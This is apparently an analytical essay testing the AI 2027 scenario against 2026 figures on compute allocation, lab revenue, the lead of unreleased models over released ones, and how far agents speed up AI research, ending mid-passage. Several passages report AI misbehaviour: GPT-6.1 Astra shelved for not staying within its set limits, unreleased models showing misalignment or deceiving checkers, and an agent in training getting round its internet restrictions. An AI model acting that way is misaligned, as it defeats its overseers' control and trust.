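In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3. Another 25 per cent goes to experiments, so about four chips test the agents' ideas for every chip that runs an agent. Dean keeps the agents' share at 6 per cent because a larger share would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too little computing power for experiments. Under the rule above, the marginal value of another agent has fallen below that of another experiment.

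The customers' share falls from 33 per cent to 13. Dean expects the company's internal work to become more valuable, and he expects the company to delay releasing its best models in 2027 because they speed up its own research so much. But the total number of chips grows 60-fold over the same period, so the number serving customers still grows about 24-fold. Training runs also lose 20 percentage points, while experiments gain 31.

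Dean calls this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast". He assumes that in 2024 OpenAI used ten times as much computing power for training runs as for experiments. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to research and experiments rather than to final training runs. Dean and Epoch AI may distinguish training runs from experiments differently. If Epoch AI is right, experiments already used a lot of computing power before agents could do much, and the jump Dean projects for 2027 would be smaller.

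### The split at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed figures on its computing spending in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware used it to work out how the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. At most 27 per cent went on serving paying customers, and up to 7 per cent on free access to its Claude models. At least 66 per cent went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

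A year earlier, serving paying customers had taken up to 44 per cent, so their share fell quickly. By the first half of 2026 their share was close to the 28 per cent that Dean had projected for that year, although his figure includes free users. The fall at Anthropic had a different cause from the one in his forecast. Anthropic was selling its strongest widely available models, and its revenue rose 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Customers' share shrank because Anthropic earned much more from each chip that served them, and its spending on research computing rose about fivefold in the meantime.

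Anthropic also says that customer demand exceeds its computing power. This is surprising if the company follows the rule strictly, because every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue, so giving them more chips looks profitable. The next customer in the queue might pay much less than the average one, or only want capacity at busy hours. Or Anthropic may expect its next model to earn more than it would lose by turning customers away now, because customers will want the better model and may go elsewhere if a rival has it first. The company treats its chips as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides them. The 66 per cent also combines training, experiments and agents for staff, so it doesn't show how much of the research spending depends on agents.

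### What agents for staff cost

OpenAI's usage figures for mid-August 2026 allow a rough estimate of the cost of agents alone. The median researcher used $600 worth a day, or $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, about as much as a well-paid employee earns. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers using agents at that rate, the total would be $150 million a year. Its revenue from July to September was about $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, so agents would take less than 0.5 per cent of revenue. If all 1,000 researchers used agents at the 90th-percentile rate of $7,000 a day, the total would be $1.75 billion a year, or about 4.4 per cent of revenue.

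Neither result is a good estimate of the total. The headcount is an assumption, and agents can work at weekends. More importantly, the median doesn't show how much the heaviest users spend, and a few of them can account for most of a total. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, which is common for quantities with a few very large values, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000 would give an average of about $3,800 a day. The annual bill for 1,000 people would then be about $940 million, or 2.4 per cent of revenue, which is six times the estimate from the median but still small.

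These calculations all use customer prices, but OpenAI's own cost may be lower, depending on whether chips are scarce. Running the agents costs OpenAI little more than electricity if it has spare capacity, but if customers would have bought the same tokens, OpenAI loses the full price they would have paid.

The estimate goes out of date quickly because agent use has been growing so fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its growth rate on trend lines fitted to the value of the agents that OpenAI's researchers use. With the October figures that TechRadar reported, a median of $2,400 and a 90th percentile of $23,000, the same calculation gives about $2.8 billion a year. That would be nearly 6 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which the company put at about $50 billion in September. Agents for staff were cheap in 2026, but three more monthly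 doublings would take the bill to about $23 billion a year.

Experiments cost far more than agents. At the $1 per chip-hour that Aschenbrenner used in his estimate, an experiment that occupies 1,000 chips for a day costs $24,000, or 40 times what the median researcher's agents cost on an August day. Agents also make it easier to start experiments. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of its coding agent, but OpenAI's stock of chips also grew a great deal over the same period, so the agents may explain only part of the increase.

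The difference matters when a developer decides how many chips customers should get. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If OpenAI raised the share for experiments from 6 to 35 per cent, as Dean's leading company does by the end of 2027, it would have to take about another $14.5 billion worth of computing power, at 2026 levels of spending, from training or from customers. Running every researcher's agents in August took perhaps a fifteenth of that amount.

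### Broad automation against research

Some economists think developers would be wrong to favour research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work, and that AI companies will therefore earn most of their money from that work and use most of their systems for it.

The argument starts from the elasticity of output, which is the percentage by which total output grows when one input grows by 1 per cent. For labour in the United States it is about 0.6, which Epoch AI puts at about five times the elasticity for research and development. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research staff. Someone who wanted to add the most to the economy would automate the work on which employers spend the most.

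Epoch AI supports this with historical data. US government statisticians estimate that privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Including publicly funded research brings the contribution to roughly 0.4 points, or a fifth of the total. Even if research explained all the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital can't account for), its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour. The firm that does the research also captures only part of the benefit, because other firms copy its ideas.

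Epoch AI also went through 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others need skills such as handling samples or directing studies, so an AI system that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs as well. This argument applies less well to AI research than to medicine, since AI researchers work on computers, but it still partly applies. An agent that could run a research project alone for a month could also run an insurance company's claims department, so the value of serving customers would jump at about the same time as the value of automating research.

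However, a developer in a race weighs its own advantage rather than the economy's total output. For example, two developers might share a market worth $100 billion a year. If one uses its agents to produce a better model six months sooner, and a fifth of the market switches to that model, the developer gains $20 billion a year in revenue, though total output may hardly change. Epoch AI's point about copying is also weaker here than in most industries, because a developer can keep a new training method secret for months and use it in all its models.

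Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Prospectuses list risks to the business, so the claim may reflect cautious wording more than strategy. But it is consistent with the company's accounts, which show that two thirds of its spending on computing goes to uses other than serving customers.

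Competition doesn't always favour research, however. Revenue pays for the next year's chips, and OpenAI regained ground on Anthropic in 2026 partly by cutting prices. Epoch AI's figures are probably a good guide to where most of the value of AI will end up, but they are a poor guide to how a company a few months ahead will use its next thousand chips, because its managers want to keep their lead over two or three rivals and can leave the rest of the economy until later.

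### When restrictions freed some chips

When OpenAI confined Astra to high-security environments in August 2026, work on other models made up for about 85 per cent of the drop in chips assigned to it. This is a small natural test of where chips go when one use for them is cut back.

OpenAI's figures also imply that Astra-class work had about a quarter of the chips in these workloads before the restriction. Within a week, the number of chips on Astra-class work fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number on other classes of model rose by 17.2 per cent. That rise equalled about 85 per cent of the chips Astra-class work lost, so the other models must have started with nearly three times as many chips. The total fell by only about 2 per cent, consistent with OpenAI's remark that it was largely unchanged.

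The July restrictions had a very different effect because they applied to the service used for training rather than a single model. In August, researchers could switch to another model, so most of the chips stayed busy.

OpenAI concludes that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise" when new controls come in. The next best use for a chip that could no longer run Astra seems to have been another research project. But the figures cover only some reinforcement-learning workloads over one week. They don't show whether the remaining 15 per cent went to customers, and a company can't easily switch a research cluster to serving customers in seven days. The numbers would also have been the same if OpenAI had simply reserved those chips for researchers in its budget. The episode is better evidence that researchers always have more experiments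 to run than that OpenAI values research above sales.

### Who pays for the chips

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's $35 billion of revenue in 2026 covers nearly nine tenths of its $40 billion computing bill. Investors cover the rest, along with salaries and all other expenses. Dean's version has the same computing cost but $45 billion of revenue, which more than covers it.

Real companies earned similar amounts, although the evidence varies in quality. Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It then reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter. That makes about $33 billion in nine months, nearly as much as OpenBrain earns in the whole year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was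 equivalent to $68 billion a year.

OpenAI's figures come from people who saw what it told investors. One unnamed source gave Bloomberg the third-quarter figure of $10 billion, and OpenAI declined to comment. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a late-September Axios report that cited unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, but this was probably too high. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the pace was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its projections.

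Anthropic's revenue figures include sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). This exaggerates Anthropic's lead by an unknown amount. *AI 2027*'s OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead, so Anthropic is the fairer comparison. By that comparison, the scenario's revenue forecast for 2026 looks roughly right or a little low.

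The companies differ much more in how far they depend on investors. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from its operations in the third quarter, more than its revenue, while Anthropic lost $567 million. But Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's contracts for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and estimates that the five largest will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the chips. That is one and a half times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic has to pay whether or not its customers stay (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its revenue growth also slowed, from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to about 47 per cent in the third.

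A developer that needs this much money from customers can't keep its AI out of the wider economy altogether. In Dean's figures, the leading company's revenue rises from $45 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027, but the average number of chips serving its customers rises only from about 1.1 million to 1.8 million. Revenue per chip therefore has to nearly double, even though the company holds back its best models for half of 2027. Such a rise is possible, since Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the spring of 2026. But Anthropic was selling strong new models at the time, and customers might not pay twice as much for the use of a chip if they knew that a much better model existed and they couldn't buy it.

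However, slow adoption across the economy would not by itself cut off funding for AI research, because a few thousand eager companies can pay for a great deal of it while most hospitals, law firms and small businesses are still deciding whether to use AI. Hindustan Times reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. Many of them use Claude to write software.

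Investors can also fund a developer for a while without customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. At the average cost of its five largest contracts, that would last about 15 months with no revenue, if it paid for nothing else. In *AI 2027*, the decisive period, from Agent-2 to superintelligence, takes about a year. A developer needs customers, or investors who expect customers, to get enough chips for such a year, but if it already had the chips and the money, it could get through the year without many sales.

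## How far the models used inside are ahead of the released ones

A developer with enough chips and money can keep its best model to itself for a while. Whether it does depends on what it would gain and lose by holding the model back, and that choice determines the size of its internal lead. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed enough about their unreleased models to allow rough estimates of this lead and to ask whether it is large enough for the fast scenarios.

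### Reasons to hold a model back

The most common reason for the gap is testing, which keeps every model inside the lab for some weeks or months. After training a model, staff look for faults, build safeguards and measure dangerous abilities. In 2026 the leading American developers also went through a voluntary government review, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* mentions along with the market pressures on release.

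A developer may also keep a very large model inside because it is expensive to run and serving it to millions of customers would take more chips than the developer can spare. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's partners would pay $125 per million output tokens for its strongest model in April 2026. At that price, a dollar buys 8,000 tokens, about a quarter of what it bought from GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. A developer can avoid this problem by releasing a smaller version, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

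Fear of misuse delayed a model's release as early as February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model that November. The feared harms did not appear, perhaps because similar models were already available elsewhere. For the next seven years developers mostly added safeguards and released their models. Fear of misuse gives a company a reason to withhold a model from the public, but little reason to stop its own staff from using it.

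A model that fails alignment tests, by ignoring its instructions or deceiving the people who check it, is dangerous wherever it runs. An Anthropic spokesperson said in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If a developer is really holding a model back because it failed these tests, we should expect it to restrict its own staff's use of the model as well.

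Secrecy towards rivals is harder to observe, because few companies admit to withholding a model for that reason. Anthropic has admitted to withholding information for that reason. It gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, access to its internal data, and then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI made the opposite choice a few weeks later, when its chief scientist,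 Pachocki (2026), published internal scores for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He accepted that this would help competitors, because he thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

The last reason to keep a model internal is that it helps build the next one, and the fast scenarios depend on this motive. It lasts longer than the others because testing ends, engineers make models cheaper to run, and developers train out the faults that tests find. Misuse also becomes a weaker argument once safeguards work or a rival sells something equally dangerous. But a developer that values a model mainly as a research tool has no reason to release it until it has a better tool, and by then customers may not want the old one.

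### Reasons to release it

The most obvious pressure to release a model is revenue, since customers pay for the chips that research needs. Rivals' launches matter as much, because a withheld model earns nothing while competitors sell something comparable. When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026, Logan Graham, who led the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months. A developer that expects an 18-month lead can hold a model back much longer than one that expects a six-month lead.

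Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising a record $81 billion according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Its new shareholders will want to see sales. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that the length of the safety pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

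Researchers like to publish their work, and in November an Anthropic mathematician asked the chief executive whether he could announce a result in the week of the share sale. But many staff at both companies want releases to slow down. Freedman thought OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some work in August.

A developer can sometimes get publicity from a strong model without releasing it. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mills reports that he used an unreleased research version of Claude, but according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, his announcement did not name the version. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check.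 Hours later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved, and its president said that reaching a real understanding would be long and difficult. If the proof holds, Anthropic will have shown investors what its models can do without having to sell those models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies but withheld it from the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were to use it to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had when it withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's latest public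 model, produced two in several hundred attempts.

Fear of misuse was probably not the only reason for the limited release. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. It had tested the model internally and with an even smaller group of outsiders, and their feedback led it to launch it this way. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising, although he thought the caution was justified this time.

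In a published risk assessment, Anthropic wrote that its staff were already using the model heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic tasks. The company therefore had the labour of its best agent, while the best model it offered nearly everyone else was Opus 4.6.

On 28 May, Anthropic said that better safeguards would let it offer Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 9 June it published the safety documentation for two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The public therefore waited about two months after the limited release, plus however long staff had been using the model before April.

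### Model 2 and its successors

Anthropic gave a different reason for holding back its next strong model, which it disclosed as "Model 2" in its August 2026 risk report. Staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, but Anthropic wrote that it had no current plans to release it. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

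Anthropic describes Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Safety doesn't seem to have been the obstacle to releasing it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, although METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

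METR's reviewers found that Anthropic had later trained two more models that it had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022, so this practice is not new.

These reviews give the best available measure of Anthropic's internal lead. The company keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, citing METR's appendix, reports in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) that Model 4 scored 178.6, which is 4.1 points higher than the 174.5 scored by Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September.

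Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the growth of the original index at about 15 points a year since April 2024. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If both versions of the index have a similar scale, Anthropic was gaining about 28 points a year, and a 4.1-point lead is about seven weeks of progress. At 15 points a year, it is a little over three months. The dates are consistent with this, since Model 4 finished training at about the time Opus 5.5 came out. The estimate is rough because the scores are second-hand and the two versions of the index may differ in scale, but a lead of half a year would be surprising.

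### The unreleased models at OpenAI

OpenAI's clearest case of a strong unreleased model is in mathematics. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The same model was behind OpenAI's claim in September to have solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

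It is unclear why the company had not released this model. Anthropic also announced, in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026), that an unreleased research version of Claude had improved a longstanding result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a particular function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros behave as the conjecture predicts, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent. Both companies had models that could do new mathematics before their customers did, but we can't infer from skill in mathematics how much a model helps with AI research. A research version may be ahead in one subject and no better than a public model at finding a bug in a training run.

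GPT-6.1 Astra is the main example of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October 2026 but shelved it because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) gives this account second-hand, from a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September. The account is consistent with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the newsletter writer Alex Heath on the record in August, that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment."

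### What employees told Axios

On 24 November Mills reported, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The sources described a debate over whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all. Some thought the control problems could be fixed, while others feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and release models too soon.

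In on-the-record replies, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow down releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money. Anthropic added that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Employees told Mills that the unreleased models were "far more powerful" than the public ones, but the article gives no figure. Their claim may be compatible with the seven-week estimate for Anthropic, although that estimate makes it sound exaggerated. METR's access ended on 29 October, so the employees may have meant newer models. They may also have been thinking of fields such as mathematics and hacking, where the gap can be much wider than on a general index.

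One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models inside and let outsiders reach them only through products for business, science or mathematics. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* describes a similar option of limited access for selected business and research users. If such products earned enough, a developer could hold back a model for years without giving up the revenue that pays for its chips.

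### Strong models that came out within weeks

On 7 August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, to high-security environments and slowed its release. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had critical cyber-attack abilities. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. The release began less than four weeks after the restrictions, but staff had been working with the model before 7 August.

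The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave the full abilities only to a small group of testers. Customers had the same model as the staff for most purposes, but the internal lead in hacking remained large.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, twelve weeks after the documentation for Fable 5. Six days later it tied with Astra for first place in a ranking of public models by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems. The ranking shows that Anthropic was selling a model at the public frontier, but not that it was selling its best model, since it had been using Model 2 internally since the summer. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later and outscored Mythos 5.1, the strongest Mythos model in METR's list, by two points on Anthropic's own index. Anthropic therefore kept improving the models it sold during the same months that it kept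 its exploratory models to itself.

### Turning a lead into a number

A lead in months means little unless we know how fast ability is growing. If ability doubles every D months, a model that is L months ahead is better by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Researchers often measure a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an internal model with a six-month lead would have a time horizon 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long as the best public model's. If the best public agent can finish tasks that take a person ten hours, the internal one could finish tasks that take about 28 hours.

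The result is sensitive to the doubling time, D. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a D of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019. The same six-month lead corresponds to a factor of about 4 with the first value and about 1.8 with the second.

The progress multiplier, m, gives a different measure, in which a delay of L months hides about

L × m

months of ordinary algorithmic progress. When m changes during the delay, we have to add up its value month by month.

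In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is using Agent-3 internally in March 2027 and releases the smaller Agent-3-mini in July, four months later. With a four-month doubling time, the first formula gives a factor of 2. For the second formula, the scenario's multiplier is 4 in March and 10 in June. If it rises steadily between those months and then stays at 10, it averages 7 over the first three months, which gives 21 months of progress, and the fourth month adds 10 more. The four-month gap then corresponds to 31 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or about two and a half years.

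The two answers look inconsistent because the first formula uses a trend from public models, which grew at an ordinary pace, while the second allows for acceleration. To combine them, suppose that algorithms and computing power each contribute half of progress, and that AI help speeds up only the algorithms. Total progress over the four months is then half of 31 plus half of 4, or 17.5 ordinary months. At a doubling every four months, this is a factor of 2^(17.5/4), or about 21, compared with 2 without acceleration.

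Neither formula is reliable for real models. The doubling formula assumes that the released model is the internal model of L months ago. If the released model is a smaller version or has heavy safeguards, it is weaker than that earlier model, and the formula understates the gap. The formula also treats ability as one quantity. Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many Firefox attacks as Opus 4.6, but it scored 94.6 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 91.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Applying the formula to the attacks, with a four-month doubling time, would imply a lead of 26 months, which is far too long for two models that Anthropic built within a short time of each other.

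The measurements are also becoming less trustworthy as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the public models' abilities in AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledged when it wrote about Model 2 that the most concrete tasks in its own tests no longer registered further gains. And if developers release fewer of their best models, a doubling time estimated from public ones will look longer than the true one. For example, Anthropic put its recent acceleration at 1.7 times in the documentation for a released model, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

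The second formula depends on m, which outsiders cannot observe and developers themselves struggle to estimate. The formula also leaves out growth in computing power and assumes that good ideas do not run out. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this figure cannot be used as m because it covers all sources of progress, not just algorithms.

Pachocki's perplexity scores offer another way to measure the lead. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of unseen text, and lower is better. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the internal model that began to solve open mathematics problems. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the newer model gave the correct next token about 16 per cent more probability on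 average, because e^0.15 is about 1.16. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a large step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in the published scores and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model.

Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and scores from different families of models are hard to compare. Pachocki stressed that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so an internal model with only a slightly better score may still be able to do something that no public model can.

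### Choice, failure and the two versions of the assumption

A developer's stated reason for withholding a model may not be the real one, as with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. One useful check is whether the developer also restricts its own use of the model. OpenAI moved Astra to high-security environments in August. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in late September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A company that only wanted to hide a research tool from its rivals would probably not have cut off its own access. Anthropic, by contrast, used Model 2 heavily and said the model was never meant for release.

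| Model | Access outside | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Over 40 organisations | Fear of misuse | Company statements |
| Model 2 | None | Company's choice | Company risk report |
| GPT-6 Astra | General release, with limits on hacking | Testing and fear of misuse | Company statements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Failed internal tests | Press report |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Manuscripts only | Unclear | Company publication |

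Only Model 2 clearly fits the motive that the strong version requires, and its advantage over Mythos 5 was small. Most of the other delays were short. Customers waited about two months for a successor to Mythos Preview and about four weeks for Astra, not counting earlier internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. The dates suggest that leads have, if anything, become shorter since then, at least until the autumn of 2026.

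The weak version describes these cases better. Staff had better agents than customers did, usually by one to three months, and used them to build the next ones. At the faster pace METR measured, a two-month lead equals about four months of progress at Anthropic's pace in 2024 and most of 2025. That is a real advantage over a rival, but far less than the two and a half years of progress that OpenBrain makes and hides in four months.

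GPT-6.1 Astra and the debate among employees point towards longer release delays, but these would support the strong version only if developers kept using the models themselves. A model that is too unreliable for customers may also be too unreliable to run a company's experiments, and OpenAI lost some of its agents' work when it shut off their tools. Under the internal-only plan that some employees described to Mills, however, staff would keep using models that the company considered too dangerous to sell. If a developer did this for a year and its research ran twice as fast as before, it would be ahead of anything its customers had by about two years of progress at the earlier pace.

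## Whether agents inside a lab speed up AI research

An internal lead matters most if the better model helps the lab build the next one sooner. By mid-2026, agents wrote about 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and many of OpenAI's researchers were running several agents at once. But researchers also have to choose ideas, wait for experiments and judge results, and faster coding does little to shorten those steps.

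### One idea, from choice to finished model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from its mistakes if training repeated each hard problem after a delay instead of at once. Turning this hunch into a better model takes many steps. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that AI researchers do and sorts them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The title refers to O\*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks but describes computer research too vaguely to show what agents can do.

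The researcher's team first has to decide whether the idea deserves people or chips that could go to other ideas. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' agents into Epoch AI's phases and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August 2026. The company says people set its research priorities and choose which results to pursue. The share of output probably understates the agents' influence on planning, because a decision can take one sentence while a training program takes thousands of lines. An agent that summarises last month's failed experiments may also affect a decision without making it.

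In the design phase, the researcher decides how long the delay should be, which problems to bring back, what to compare the new method with, and what result would show that it has failed. Thinking of something to try is often quick. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, based on conversations with eight researchers in 2024, found that they formed hypotheses quickly and spent much longer implementing them, although both were essential.

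Agents do the most in implementation, which includes changing the training program, preparing the data and writing tests. Code for research and infrastructure was already the largest category of agents' output at OpenAI in January, and it has grown since then.

The run phase begins when the researcher starts a small training run and watches for faults. At OpenAI, agents' output on run monitoring and technical help rose notably between January and August. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel where those questions went instead. An agent can detect and restart a run that crashes overnight, which may save the researcher half a day, but it can't make a two-day run finish in an hour.

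Analysis means finding out whether a new method's gain over the old one is real. Scores vary between runs of the same method, so the researcher has to check that the gain is larger than this variation and doesn't come from a bug. Agents have become good at a simpler version of this work. In CORE-Bench, a test that Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. But the right answer in each case was already known, which isn't true when testing a new idea.

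Finally, the researcher reports the results to colleagues, who decide whether to try the method at a larger scale. If they do, the cycle starts again with a more expensive experiment. Agents can draft the report easily, and Epoch AI points out that they may not need one if they can pass results to one another in other ways.

### How the slow steps limit the gain

A simple formula shows how much a lab gains when agents speed up only some of these steps. Let f be the share of the work, measured in time before automation, that agents take over, and let s be how many times faster they do it. Then

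speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents do eight weeks of a ten-week project ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 of a week. The other two weeks of work are unchanged, so the project takes 2.8 weeks, a speed-up of about 3.6. If agents could take over only five of the ten weeks, the project would always take at least five weeks, and the speed-up could never exceed 2 however fast the agents became. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

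| Share of work automated (f) | Agents 2 times faster | Agents 10 times faster | Agents infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80 per cent | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once agents are about ten times faster than people, a lab gains more by giving them a larger share of the work than by making them faster. The Next Web reports that as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review of that code became the bottleneck.

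The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before it, but a researcher can begin a second project while the first one trains, and agents can build five versions of an idea side by side. A lab may therefore finish more ideas a month than the formula suggests if it has enough chips to test them. The formula also holds the quality of the work constant, but an agent that finds a bug before a two-week run begins shortens the part of the project that the formula treats as fixed. However, agents also create new work, because someone has to brief them and check what they produce, and a lab that doesn't count this time will overestimate s.

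Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more general account. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to one result. With n equally important tasks, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the output of each, the combined research effort is

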